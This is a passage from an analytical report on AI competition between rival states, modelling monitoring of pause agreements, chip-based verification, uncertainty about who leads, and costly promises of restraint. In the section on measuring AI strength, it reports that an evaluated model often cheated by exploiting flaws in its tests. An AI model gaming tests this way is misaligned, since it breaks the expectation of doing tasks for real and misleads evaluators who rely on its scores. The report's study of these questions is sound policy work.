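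An agreement could limit the growth in computing power, which Gan treats as given. The follower's catch-up time falls during the pause only because chips accumulate, so a freeze on new chips would stop the decline. A freeze seems the most direct remedy, although it would be expensive for both economies and give inspectors one more thing to verify.

Gan stresses that 18.9 months is not a forecast, and a few of the model's assumptions call for caution. One is that the leader loses its position once the follower overtakes the paused frontier. In the same example, a leader that waited out the full pause would still reach the final stage of development first, so a breakout is decisive only if the follower can do something important with a temporary lead.

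A follower that fears exploitation will worry more about a breakout by the leader. For that case, Gan assumes that the follower has 12 months to respond, no matter how long the pause has lasted. If the leader's secret progress also speeds up as chips accumulate, and an advance equal to its first 12 months at full speed would be decisive, cooperation ends at month 12.4 instead.

The danger of racing also has opposing effects, because it makes the agreement worth more but the leader's threat to respond less believable. At the scenario's own estimate of an 80 percent risk of catastrophe from a race, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat isn't believable. It becomes believable after 6.1 months, once safety research has made a race more survivable, and cooperation then lasts only until month 10.4. If unrestrained development carries only a 25 percent risk of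 catastrophe, the threat is believable from the start, but the agreement is worth less and cooperation ends almost immediately.

### Why near equals need more monitoring

A large gap in strength gives the leader time, because a follower that breaks out of the agreement must first catch up. When rivals are close in strength, the leader has less time, even though neither side can easily dominate. A follower six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12 if it had as much computing power as the leader. Deterring it would then take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, more than either country would pay for.

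When two rivals are exactly level, any secret advance puts one of them ahead at once, so an agreement can work only if a small lead is worth little. In Gan's example, cooperation is impossible from the start if a six-month lead is decisive. If a country needs a 12-month lead before it can take advantage of its rival, cooperation lasts until month 12.4.

Cheaper monitoring helps most when the countries are nearly equal. If monitoring costs half as much as assumed, they need a window of only 3.45 months, so even the follower that could catch up in 4.4 months can join an agreement, at least at first.

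Gan's main example may therefore be too optimistic when applied to the United States and China. In it, the follower's own research capacity is only what 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power would provide. That looks low for China, though nobody outside the Chinese government can be sure how much computing power China could devote to a secret program.

### What the parties still have to know about strength

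Monitoring spares the parties from agreeing on who is ahead, but they still have to know how long they have to respond. In Gan's model, that time depends on how much the follower can do without the leader. Two followers can be six months behind and moving at the same speed, yet need different amounts of time to catch up with a leader that has stopped. One that relies mostly on the leader's methods would need 12 months, while one that has half the leader's computing power and does all its own research would need only six.

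A calculation of this report's own, using Gan's payoffs, shows what happens if the leader mistakes the second follower for the first. The countries set monitoring at 0.032 findings per month, which is right for a 12-month window. In six months, this catches a breakout only about 17 percent of the time. The expected payoff from breaking out is then

0.17 × 1.0 + 0.83 × 3.2 ≈ 2.82

This is more than the 2.5 from mutual restraint, so the follower has reason to break out. Discovering the mistake in time wouldn't save the agreement either, because deterrence would need about 0.064 findings per month and the countries will pay for at most 0.056.

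The opposite mistake also does damage. If the window is 12 months but the leader believes it is six, the leader will reject an agreement that would have worked.

Allowing a margin for error reduces what the countries gain from the agreement. Enough monitoring for a nine-month window would let them safely overestimate it by up to three months, but would cut each one's net gain over racing from 0.64 to 0.35. The most they could ever cover is a window of 6.89 months, at which point the agreement would be no better for them than a race.

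Beliefs about strength also matter because each country compares the agreement with what it would get from a race. Gan assumes that each would get half of the control. If the leader would get 55 percent, the follower gains less from restraint and is more tempted to cheat, so cooperation ends at month 10.8. At 60 percent, it ends at month 2.9.

On the monitoring view, the parties need less information than a full comparison of strength would provide, but more than a check on conduct would. They need a dependable estimate of the shortest time in which the other could catch up or pull away. They might get one by counting chips and limiting how many each side may have. But a precise count also reveals strength, which a government may want to hide for the reasons Coe and Vaynman give. Hidden strength could therefore leave the parties with too little monitoring, even if it never caused a conflict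 directly.

### Keeping a defector's head start small

The same difficulty looks more manageable if an agreement can limit how much anyone gains by breaking it first. In *Part III* of the study of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees mentioned earlier, Aarne and Petrie (2025) make the size of that gain the main test of an agreement's stability. A secure processor on each AI chip would prove how the owner used the chip, and could also block certain computations.

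In their model, the value of cooperation is 1 and the value of winning a race is 1.5. Losing counts as 0, and so does a catastrophe, which has a 10 percent chance of happening if the countries race. Let *p* be the chance that a country wins after being the first to break the agreement. It should keep the agreement if

1.5 × 0.9 × *p* < 1

Cheating makes sense only if *p*, the defector's chance of winning, is above about 0.74, or roughly three-to-one odds. Aarne and Petrie think that quick detection could keep the odds well below that. The two sides don't need to know exactly who is ahead, as long as both are confident that neither could have such good odds.

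The result is sensitive to how much a country wants to win. If winning is worth 2, the limit on *p* falls to 0.56, so a small head start would be enough to break the agreement. Aarne and Petrie also acknowledge that a government would probably prefer defeat by a rival to a catastrophe that destroyed everyone. If losing is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit falls from 0.74 to about 0.68.

A country that is already ahead may have good odds of winning without cheating. With the original values, a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning would decline to join the agreement, since racing is worth 1.08 to it and cooperation is worth 1. It would join if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17 percent, or if the follower offered terms that raised the value of cooperation by at least 8 percent.

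Aarne and Petrie use this test to compare two ways of using the chips. In a verification-based agreement, owners use the chips to prove that they are complying, but an owner can still break the rules openly. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips block forbidden work, and the rules change only when enough of the parties sign an update.

An agreement that enforces restrictions by locking chips can leave the honest party worse off than one that relies on verification. If one country finds a way around the restrictions, its own chips run freely while its rival's stay locked. Under a verification-based agreement, the rival could drop its restraint as soon as it noticed a violation. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect verification to be more stable in most cases.

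They make an exception for cases where a short burst of forbidden work could be decisive, because blocking the work would then be better than reporting it. With nearly instant verification, this exception would apply only if the decisive step took just hours, which they didn't find plausible in 2025. But instant reports come only from chips that the inspectors know about, and a secret data center might run for months before being detected.

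### What an AI agreement could check in late 2026

Physical things would be the easiest to check. Training the most advanced systems takes many thousands of specialized chips. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) think this probably makes large projects visible to rival governments for now, but they warn that it could change. Aarne and Petrie add that no country can yet make the most advanced chips alone, so inspectors could track chips from the factory.

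Establishing what known chips are doing is harder, and Barnett and Scher listed it among the open research questions in 2025. Manufacturers already sell chips with some of the necessary security features, but Aarne and Petrie doubt that features meant for commercial customers would withstand an attack by a government. They suggest that each of two rival blocs supply its own processor for every device, and that the device shut down if the two processors disagree. They would also test a random sample of finished devices. If 1,000 devices had been tampered with and inspectors examined one in every thousand of all devices, they would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one of them.

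Such hardware could ease the trade-off between transparency and security, much as the sensor at the missile plant did in 1987. A chip could prove that a training run stayed within an agreed size without revealing the model or its purpose. But the tamper-proof version was still a proposal when Aarne and Petrie described it, and Plan A needs a lot of similar equipment. Friedman writes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan would require declarations and retrofits covering about 99 percent of the world's AI computing power. He adds that, by the plan's own assessment, many of the essential verification systems don't exist yet. The think tank IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

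So if both governments allowed inspections under an agreement signed in late 2026, inspectors could probably check the number and location of most large clusters of chips. They could learn much less about what those chips were computing, and finding undeclared sites would depend on ordinary intelligence work. In Gan's terms, monitoring would be expensive and slow, and those are the conditions in which near equals have the most trouble reaching an agreement.

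Friedman also objects that monitoring can reveal a violation but can't give a state a reason to keep accepting the agreement as its relative power changes. This is right, and Gan's model implies the same, since better monitoring can't help once restraint is worth no more than a race. But a state that prefers restraint to a race may still abandon it out of fear, and monitoring can prevent that.

Deciding what to check may be the hardest problem in monitoring a limit on exploitation. Aarne and Petrie discuss a promise that would let a leader keep advancing as long as it developed nothing that threatened other states' security, such as a way to defeat their nuclear deterrents. Leaders would much prefer this to giving up their advantage. But inspectors can look for known threats, such as advanced missile defenses, more easily than for threats nobody has thought of. To rule those out, they might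 have to monitor the leader's entire research system.

By the time a new threat appeared, the follower could be too far behind to negotiate. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect followers to press for limits on the gap itself while they still have some leverage. Such limits could include sharing advanced models or giving each side a veto over new training runs. These would be easier to verify than a promise about how the leader will use its technology, but the leader would have to give up much more.

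## Does not knowing who is ahead help or hurt?

Rivals who agree to limit the gap between them need a way to measure it. But with an accurate measure, the leader would also know how safely it could exploit its lead, so the rivals might be better off without one. In some models, a party that is unsure whether it is ahead behaves more cautiously. In others, hidden strength causes wars and arms races that both sides would have avoided if they had known each other's strength.

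### Why strength in AI is hard to establish

A government could start with published test results, but these are imprecise even when nobody is hiding anything. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes half the time. In January, one of the measure's designers wrote a note on its limitations (METR 2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated time horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from under 2 hours to over 20. The designer saw little sense in caring whether a model was 10 or 20 percent above the previous best.

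The estimates have become less reliable as models have improved. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing a mistake in its statistical model had cut recent results by up to 20 percent. Since May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running list of results, has included a warning that figures above 16 hours are unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often cheated by exploiting flaws in the tests. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust.

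METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026), so the 16-hour warning applies to the older set. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), presenting the update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, still describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI show it handling much shorter tasks than the benchmarks suggest.

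A single test can also produce very different scores for the same model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which a model has to work out the rules and goals for itself. ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9 percent with another. The standard harness works the same way for every company's model and leaves each model to decide what to keep in its notes. The other lets a model use its maker's own features for preserving earlier reasoning and condensing long conversations. ARC Prize publishes both scores because the first shows how models compare on equal terms and the second shows how well a model does with the tools its maker designed for it. OpenAI had described the effect of such features in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores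 on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

People easily confuse scores from different harnesses. The Next Web, in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, says that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent, from a more favorable harness, with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, from the standard one. If two countries had identical models at Astra's level, and each tested its own with the more favorable harness and its rival's with the standard one, each would conclude that it was 37 points ahead.

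Secrecy makes comparison harder still, because companies have stronger models than the ones they release. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. Anthropic had invited METR in, and a government with a military program would presumably show its rival far less.

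### How doubt could restrain a leader

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued that people can agree on rules more easily before they know how the rules will affect them. Someone who can't predict whether they will be in the majority or the minority has reason to choose rules acceptable from either position. Economists now call this the veil of uncertainty. In the 6/4 example, two rivals with an even chance of leading would each expect 5 per period from restraint and 4 from exploitation, so both would choose restraint.

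Buchanan and Tullock were mainly explaining how people choose a constitution, not why they would obey it later. Technological rivals have to choose again in every period whether to show restraint. In the example, a leader gains more from exploitation than from restraint when the turnover probability is 0.05, so a rival that sincerely favored restraint before the race would abandon it on learning that it had won.

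Doubt about who is ahead can have a larger effect if it continues after the agreement begins. This report's own calculation, which follows, keeps the turnover probability at 0.05 and assumes that neither party ever learns who is ahead. A party that breaks the agreement exploits its rival if it is ahead. If it is behind, its attempt fails and the leader exploits it instead. These roles reverse whenever the lead changes.

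| The party's true position | Value of keeping the agreement | Value of breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead | 55.3 | 61.1 |
| Behind | 44.7 | 18.9 |

Breaking the agreement gains 5.8 for a party that is ahead and loses 25.8 for a party that is behind. If *p* is the party's confidence that it is ahead, it will break the agreement only if

5.8*p* > 25.8(1 − *p*)

This requires *p* to be above about 0.82. A leader that is certain of its position exploits its lead, but one that is only 75 percent sure keeps the agreement. Even if the lead never changed hands, doubt could sustain the agreement, because each party would comply unless it was more than 67 percent confident of being ahead.

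The result depends heavily on what happens to a party that tries to exploit a lead but is actually behind. If it could fail and then return to the agreement without penalty, it would risk nothing by trying, and no amount of doubt about who is ahead would deter it. The 6/4 split is also questionable, because nobody can give the leader the larger share without knowing who the leader is. If restraint gives both parties 5 instead, the threshold falls from 82 to 74 percent. The assumption that no further information arrives is the hardest to defend, since rivals would keep watching each other throughout the agreement.

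### When ignorance makes a race safer

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) reaches a similar conclusion about AI development. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful system. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

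A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is the level of enmity. When *e* is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for the team as a disaster.

When two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, a team that lowers its safety level *s* by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it has added to the risk of disaster. The benefit and the harm balance when *se*/μ = 1/2, so each team chooses *s* = μ/(2*e*), or complete safety if that number is above 1.

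If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(1 + *e*). If both know everything, the leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is the size of its lead. Again, neither figure can go above 1. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | Range of capability (μ) | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Both know everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
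| 1 | 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Teams are always safest when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. But when teams know their own capabilities, hiding them from rivals isn't always safer than making them public. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if it is weak, so the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak. When all capabilities are public, the leader takes large risks whenever its rival is close behind. Both situations become rarer as capabilities vary more widely, but the chance that both teams are weak falls faster, which favors secrecy. With less enmity between the teams, a small lead is enough to make the leader careful, so openness can be safer.

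In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to the case of complete ignorance, because people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. That is much less true in 2026, when developers can test their own systems and at least the public versions of their rivals' systems. The comparison between private and public knowledge is now more relevant, but there is no general answer to which is better.

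Their model also includes no agreement, and the danger in it comes from careless development, not from the winner exploiting the loser. They mention that secrecy can interfere with building trust, which would make agreements between teams harder to reach. Not knowing who is ahead could therefore make an unrestrained race safer but also make it less likely that the teams avoid racing altogether.

### Bluffs and secret programs

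Fearon's article on the causes of war offers another explanation besides the commitment problem. States know things about their own strength that their rivals don't, and they have reason to misrepresent that strength. Because a weak state would also claim to be strong to get better terms, rivals may not believe a strong state's truthful claim.

In the example with the 82 percent threshold, a follower can expect 18.9 if the leader is certain of its position, but 44.7 if the follower can create enough doubt to bring the leader's confidence below the threshold. Any follower would want to create that doubt, so a sensible leader would discount whatever the follower claimed. A leader's modesty isn't good evidence either, because a leader that plans to break the agreement would like its rival to relax.

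Bluffing can also provoke the rival. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) describes how the Soviet Union exaggerated its long-range missile force in the late 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev claimed in 1957 that his factories were producing missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately thought the Soviets were far ahead. The United States responded by building missiles quickly. By the time it discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965, the United States had more than 1,000.

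In 2008 the political scientists Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori asked why states become uncertain about each other's strength. In their model, states can arm in secret before they bargain. If a rival were sure that a state had armed, the rival would make concessions, so the state could save the cost of arming. If the rival were sure that the state hadn't armed, the state could gain by arming secretly. Each state therefore has reason to stay unpredictable, even though this makes war more likely. Negotiators who hope that doubt will restrain both parties can't assume that the doubt is fixed, because each party will try to shape it to its own advantage.

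Secret programs can also lead a state to attack a rival on suspicion alone, a danger Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro analyze in *Known Unknowns* (2014). The threat of attack deters a state from building a powerful new weapon if everyone can see it start, but a state that might finish before anyone notices has reason to try. Debs and Monteiro find that the more effective preventive attacks are, the more likely they are to hit a state that isn't building anything. Their main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

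Suppose the rival would lose 10 if a secret program succeeded and 3 if it attacked. It will attack if it thinks there is more than a 30 percent chance that the program exists. If better weapons reduce the loss from attacking to 1, a suspicion of just over 10 percent is enough, and at that level almost nine out of ten targets would have no such program. In a technology race, a follower might have this suspicion about a leader that seems close to entrenching itself, or a leader might have it about a follower that seems close to catching up.

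When relative strength cannot be verified, both parties may also feel sure that they are ahead. Suppose both parties in the 6/4 example put their own chance of leading at 85 percent. One of them must be wrong, but both will break the agreement, because each expects 54.7 from breaking it and 53.7 from keeping it. Together they will actually get 80 instead of 100. If they had judged from the same evidence, their estimates would have added up to 100 percent, and at most one of them could have passed the threshold for breaking the agreement.

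AI Prospects' *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* also argues that rivals can interpret the same uncertainty in very different ways and miscalculate as a result. If each rival has a test that favors its own side, the tests could do more harm than having none.

Rivals who judge their uncertainty realistically may still be unable to write terms that fit their situation. *The IAEA Solution*, by Stafford and Trager, models a self-enforcing pact in which the follower gives up one technology and the leader shares its discoveries in others. When the rewards of leadership are high, the pact can prevent a race only for some sizes of the gap between them, so rivals who don't know how large the gap is can't tell whether the pact would hold.

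### How decisive a small lead is

Emery-Xu and colleagues extend the model in *Racing to the Precipice* by adding luck. In the earlier model, the team with the highest score always wins. In theirs, two states compete, and a state whose net performance exceeds its rival's by *d* wins with probability

1 / (1 + *e*^(−*md*))

where *e* is now the mathematical constant. The parameter *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. With *m* at 2, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 55 percent chance of winning. With *m* at 6, the same lead gives 65 percent, and with *m* at 20 it gives 88 percent.

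They compare the same three levels of knowledge. States that know nothing about capabilities, including their own, are always at least as safe as states that know only their own. Whether this private knowledge is safer than public knowledge of everyone's capabilities depends on *m*. With public knowledge, states that are far apart learn this and compete less, while states that are close together cut corners to win. Private knowledge is safer when small leads are very decisive, because cutting corners then matters more, and public knowledge is safer when luck plays a larger part. In one simulation with high enmity, the safer of the two changes at *m* = 6.

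They illustrate these effects with four historical cases:

| What states knew | Far apart | Close together |
|---|---|---|
| Only their own capability | Long-range missile race (high risk) | South Africa's nuclear program (low risk) |
| Each other's capability | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (low risk) | Space Race (high risk) |

Under the treaty, states such as Argentina and Brazil could see how far behind they were and chose not to race. The Soviet Union openly demonstrated its lead in the Space Race by launching Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States hurried to launch its own satellite within four months. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons without prompting its rivals to do the same.

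Emery-Xu and colleagues chose each case to illustrate one combination, so the cases make the theory easier to follow but don't test it. The missile race also fits the theory awkwardly because the United States was wrong about who was ahead. The danger therefore came from a false belief as well as from a lack of public information.

They also think that races become more decisive as a technology matures. Around 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942, the United States could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take. If AI follows the same pattern, openness about strength would make a race safer early on and more dangerous near the end.

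This model leaves out agreements too. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest adding them in later work, and note that information could then play a different role by letting each state base its conduct on the other's. A self-enforcing agreement needs that information, because a party that can't see a breach can't punish it. The benefits of not knowing who is ahead therefore don't extend to not knowing what the other side is doing.

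### What uncertainty means in "Are we Doomed to an AI Race?"

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, preprint, May 2026) asks when two states would each choose to pause the development of superintelligence. It finds that a pause is easier to sustain when there is more uncertainty. However, both states in the model know exactly how large the gap between them is, so this finding doesn't show that not knowing who is ahead helps.

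A state that races accepts a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins. Let *W* be the winner's advantage, where 1 means that the winner takes everything, and let *C* be the cost of a catastrophe, where 1 equals the value of winning safely. Let *R* be the rival's chance of winning if both pause, and σ the degree of uncertainty. If its rival pauses, a state will pause as well when

*C* ≥ (*W* / 0.15) × (1 − *e*^(−0.15/σ)) × *R* − 1

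When σ is 0.1, two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race can sustain a pause if a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. This threshold drops to about 0.8 when σ is 0.2.

Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. In their formulas, though, one of the two states always wins, and a higher σ makes the result depend more on luck. A higher σ therefore has the same effect as a lower *m* in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues.

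They also expect uncertainty about who is ahead to help, but they offer this only as a conjecture for future work. The following check uses their formulas but is this report's own calculation. With σ at 0.1, suppose the gap between the states gives the leader an 88 percent chance of winning if both pause. A follower that knows it is behind will pause only if a catastrophe is at least 3.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If neither state knows which is ahead, both will pause once that ratio reaches about 0.7.

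The difference is large because the follower has the most to gain from racing. A state that might already be well ahead can't be sure it needs to take the risk. This supports the conjecture, at least when the states choose only once and neither has better information than the other.

### Revealing strength without exposing a weak point

If hidden strength causes wars, revealing it could help prevent them, but an inspection can reveal too much, as Coe and Vaynman found. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) proposes a way around this, using an example of two countries that dispute territory. Country 1 makes an offer, and country 2 either accepts it or fights. Country 1 doesn't know whether country 2's army is strong or weak. Inspectors could find out, but they would also discover a weak point that country 1 could attack.

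Suppose the territory is worth 1 and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. Country 2 wins 70 percent of the time if it is strong and 30 percent if it is weak. A strong country 2 will therefore accept no less than 0.6 of the territory, and a weak one no less than 0.2. If country 1 thinks there is less than a two-thirds chance that country 2 is strong, it does best to offer 0.2, and a strong country 2 then fights.

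A strong country 2 could prevent the war by admitting inspectors, but it would gain nothing. Once country 1 knew that country 2 was strong, it would offer 0.6, which is what country 2 expects from fighting. Country 1 would also learn from the inspections where to attack.

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose making disclosure depend on a commitment from the other side. Each country hands its decisions to a device, such as a computer program, that responds to the other country's device. Country 2's device would admit inspectors only if country 1's was bound to offer, say, 0.7 and not to exploit the weak point. Country 1 would keep 0.3, more than the 0.2 it would expect from a war with a strong opponent. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that devices like these can support any feasible outcome in which each party gets at least what it could secure if the others punished it.

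The proposal requires that a party can withhold information but can't fake it. It also requires binding commitments that depend on each other, which DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge are beyond current systems. For states, the need for binding commitments brings back the original problem, because Country 1 has to keep its promise to spare the weak point after learning where it is. A leader that could bind itself to that promise could just as well bind itself not to exploit its lead.

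Narrower disclosures require less trust. At the missile plant that American inspectors monitored after 1987, for example, a sensor checked one fact without revealing designs. But even a disclosure that gave away no secrets could do harm if a leader learned from it that it was ahead, because the leader would lose the doubt that had been holding it back. A follower would probably do better to prove that it could make exploitation harmful to the leader than to prove where it ranked.

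### Whether doubt is shared and whether it lasts

The 82 percent threshold applies when neither party has better information than the other. Suppose instead that party A has a spy in party B's program, and B knows it. If A is ahead, it will exploit B whatever B does. B's choice therefore matters only if B is ahead, so B acts as though it were and breaks the agreement, even though its own evidence gives it only an even chance of being ahead. If B didn't know about the spy, the agreement could hold only if A started out behind, and only until A took the lead.

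Secrecy on both sides leads to the same result if each party knows its own strength. Suppose strength runs from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and the stronger party leads. A party at 90 is 90 percent confident of being ahead, so it breaks the agreement. An 80 percent chance of being ahead would not be enough to make a party at 80 do the same. But a rival above 82 will break the agreement anyway, so this party's choice matters only if its rival is below 82. In that case it has about a 98 percent chance of being ahead, so it breaks the agreement too. The same reasoning then applies to everyone above 67, then above 54, and so on until nobody complies.

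This makes the case for ignorance much weaker than the original calculation suggested. Rivals normally know more about themselves than about each other, and that kind of ignorance doesn't sustain restraint here. Doubt helps only if neither side can resolve it by looking at its own program. The parties can have some evidence about who is ahead, but even the one with the most encouraging evidence has to remain less than 82 percent confident that it is ahead.

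For restraint to last, the doubt about who is ahead also has to last. If both parties in the original example were sure to find out next period, each would comply for now unless it was more than 67 percent confident of being ahead. The leader would then exploit its lead as soon as it knew. If they had a 20 percent chance of finding out each year, the threshold would be about 71 percent, and restraint would last five years on average. The United States took about four years to learn the truth about Soviet missiles, and by the end it had satellites to help.

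For AI, this kind of doubt is more plausible about what a lead is worth than about who has the better model. A government can test its own systems but may have no idea whether they would defeat another country's defenses, and its rival may be equally unsure. Perhaps only a real confrontation would settle the question. But the leading country could learn a good deal by trying its systems against a weaker country first, and a widening lead would make it more confident even without that test. Its doubt would then disappear when it was most tempted to exploit the lead.

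## Can a future leader bind itself in advance?

If a leader's doubts fade as its lead widens, the best time to limit what it can do is before it has the lead. Patell and Guest consider how the United States could credibly promise restraint, so that a rival wouldn't start a preventive war out of fear for its own independence.

A promise not to exploit a future lead faces two difficulties. First, a large lead would make today's penalties matter much less. Losing $1 trillion would badly hurt the United States now, but would hurt it much less if AI had made its economy ten times as large. Second, a government's intentions may change, and no government has ever held the kind of power that would show whether they last.

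### Four kinds of costly promise

An aggressive government would promise restraint as readily as a peaceful one, so a promise alone proves little. Patell and Guest see some value in regular talks, which can provide fresh evidence that a government's aims haven't changed, but a promise has to be costly to be convincing. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) distinguishes four kinds of cost by when a party incurs them and whether they depend on what it does later.

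| Kind of cost | When the party pays | Example | Effect on a leader's later choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilizing troops | None |
| Installment | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a nuclear base abroad | None |
| Tied hands | Later, if it breaks its word | A public promise | Makes exploitation more costly |
| Reducible | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its word | A deposit | Makes exploitation more costly |

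Most of this research concerns threats, and Patell and Guest adapt it to promises of restraint. In Quek's experiments, reducible costs made signals more credible even when they were low, while the other three kinds of cost did so only when they were high. This result mildly supports the use of deposits, but a signal can look credible to an observer without giving a leader enough reason to keep its word.

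A government that binds itself with a public promise relies on somebody to punish it for breaking that promise. American voters might not want to punish a president for deceiving an adversary if the country gained from it, and other countries might no longer be able to. The United States would still lose the goodwill it could have had by simply outgrowing its rivals, but Patell and Guest doubt that this loss would be enough to deter it.

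Congress could make exploitation harder by requiring the president to consult it before using force. The wording would matter because a quick attack by autonomous weapons might have fallen outside a bill introduced in 2014, which covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. Presidents can also limit what they tell Congress about covert operations. Like Myerson's strong court, Congress would protect the follower only if it objected to exploitation, and a later Congress could repeal the law.

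### Why an aggressive party can imitate a restrained one

Patell and Guest use a simple game to show what each kind of cost can achieve. The future leader is either restrained, in which case it gains nothing from domination, or aggressive, in which case it gains *V*. Only the future leader knows which it is. The game has three steps:

1. The future leader chooses how large a cost, *m*, to attach to its promise.
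2. The follower sees *m* and decides whether to start a preventive war, which costs each side *c*.
3. If the follower waits, the leader gains a decisive advantage and decides whether to exploit it. Exploitation costs the follower *L*, which is more than *c*.

The follower gets −*c* from war, −*L* from exploitation and 0 if the leader refrains. The leader's payoffs depend on the kind of cost, with *V* equal to 0 if it is restrained:

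| Outcome | Tied hands | Reducible | Sunk | Installment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The follower attacks | −*c* | −*c* − *m* | −*c* − *m* | −*c* |
| The leader exploits its advantage | *V* − *m* | *V* − *m* | *V* − *m* | *V* − *m* |
| The leader refrains | 0 | 0 | −*m* | −*m* |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *c* is 3, *V* is 8 and *L* is 10. A restrained party would pay a sunk cost of up to 3 to avoid a war. An aggressive party would pay up to 11, because it would avoid the war and also gain 8 from domination. It can therefore match any payment a restrained party would make. Since restraint would not recover the money, it still exploits its advantage after paying.

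Installment costs fail for the same reason. In practice, a leader that stops paying might alert the follower, a benefit the game leaves out, but by then the leader may no longer care whether the follower knows.

Tied hands and reducible costs can work because the leader bears the penalty only if it exploits its advantage. The penalty must be at least as large as the gain from domination. If that gain is 8 and the penalty is 7, an aggressive party would make the promise, wait until it was dominant, then break it and still gain 1.

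When the penalty is that large, restrained and aggressive parties both make the promise and both keep it. The follower learns nothing about the leader's intentions from the promise but can rely on it anyway, which is useful when intentions are hard to read. However, the required penalty is large. In the 6/4 example with a turnover probability of 0.2, entrenchment was worth 80 to the leader and restraint was worth 52.2, so the penalty would have to be worth about 28, more than half of what the leader expects from restraint.

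### When a promise can reveal intentions

In the basic game, no promise can show whether a party is aggressive or restrained, because even an aggressive party would rather make the promise and keep it than fight a war now.

Patell and Guest find an exception when an aggressive party is afraid to leave its advantage unused, perhaps because its rival might then build powerful AI too. Let *r* be what an aggressive party loses by refraining. With tied hands or reducible costs, the two types behave differently if

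*r* ≥ *c* and *m* ≥ *V* + *c*

With the numbers above, *r* must be at least 3 and the penalty at least 11. A restrained party makes the promise because it never expects to incur the penalty. An aggressive party refuses because it would rather fight now than incur the penalty or leave its advantage unused. The follower then attacks the party that refused. So the promise reveals who is dangerous, but only because a dangerous party prefers war to making it.

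Sunk costs can't separate the two types even in this case. The cost would have to be at least 11 to deter an aggressive party from imitating a restrained one, but a restrained party would rather face a war that costs it 3.

Patell and Guest also let a restrained party become aggressive, with probability *p*, before it gains its advantage. The follower will wait only if *p* is no more than *c*/*L*, which is 30 percent here. They apply this limit to the case where both types keep the promise, which seems to be a mistake, because a penalty large enough to deter an aggressive party will also deter a restrained party that turns aggressive. The danger is a later government that wants domination more than anyone expected. If *V* rises from 8 to 15, a penalty of 8 no longer deters it, so the parties would have to set the penalty high enough to deter the most ambitious government they think likely.

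### Deposits and automatic forfeits

A penalty of this size would probably have to be material. The future leader could place valuable assets in escrow with a third party and lose them if it broke its promise. But if the assets were due back on a fixed date, it could wait until then to break the promise. Patell and Guest therefore suggest computing hardware. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely for as long as it kept its word. If it broke its word, the host could seize or destroy them.

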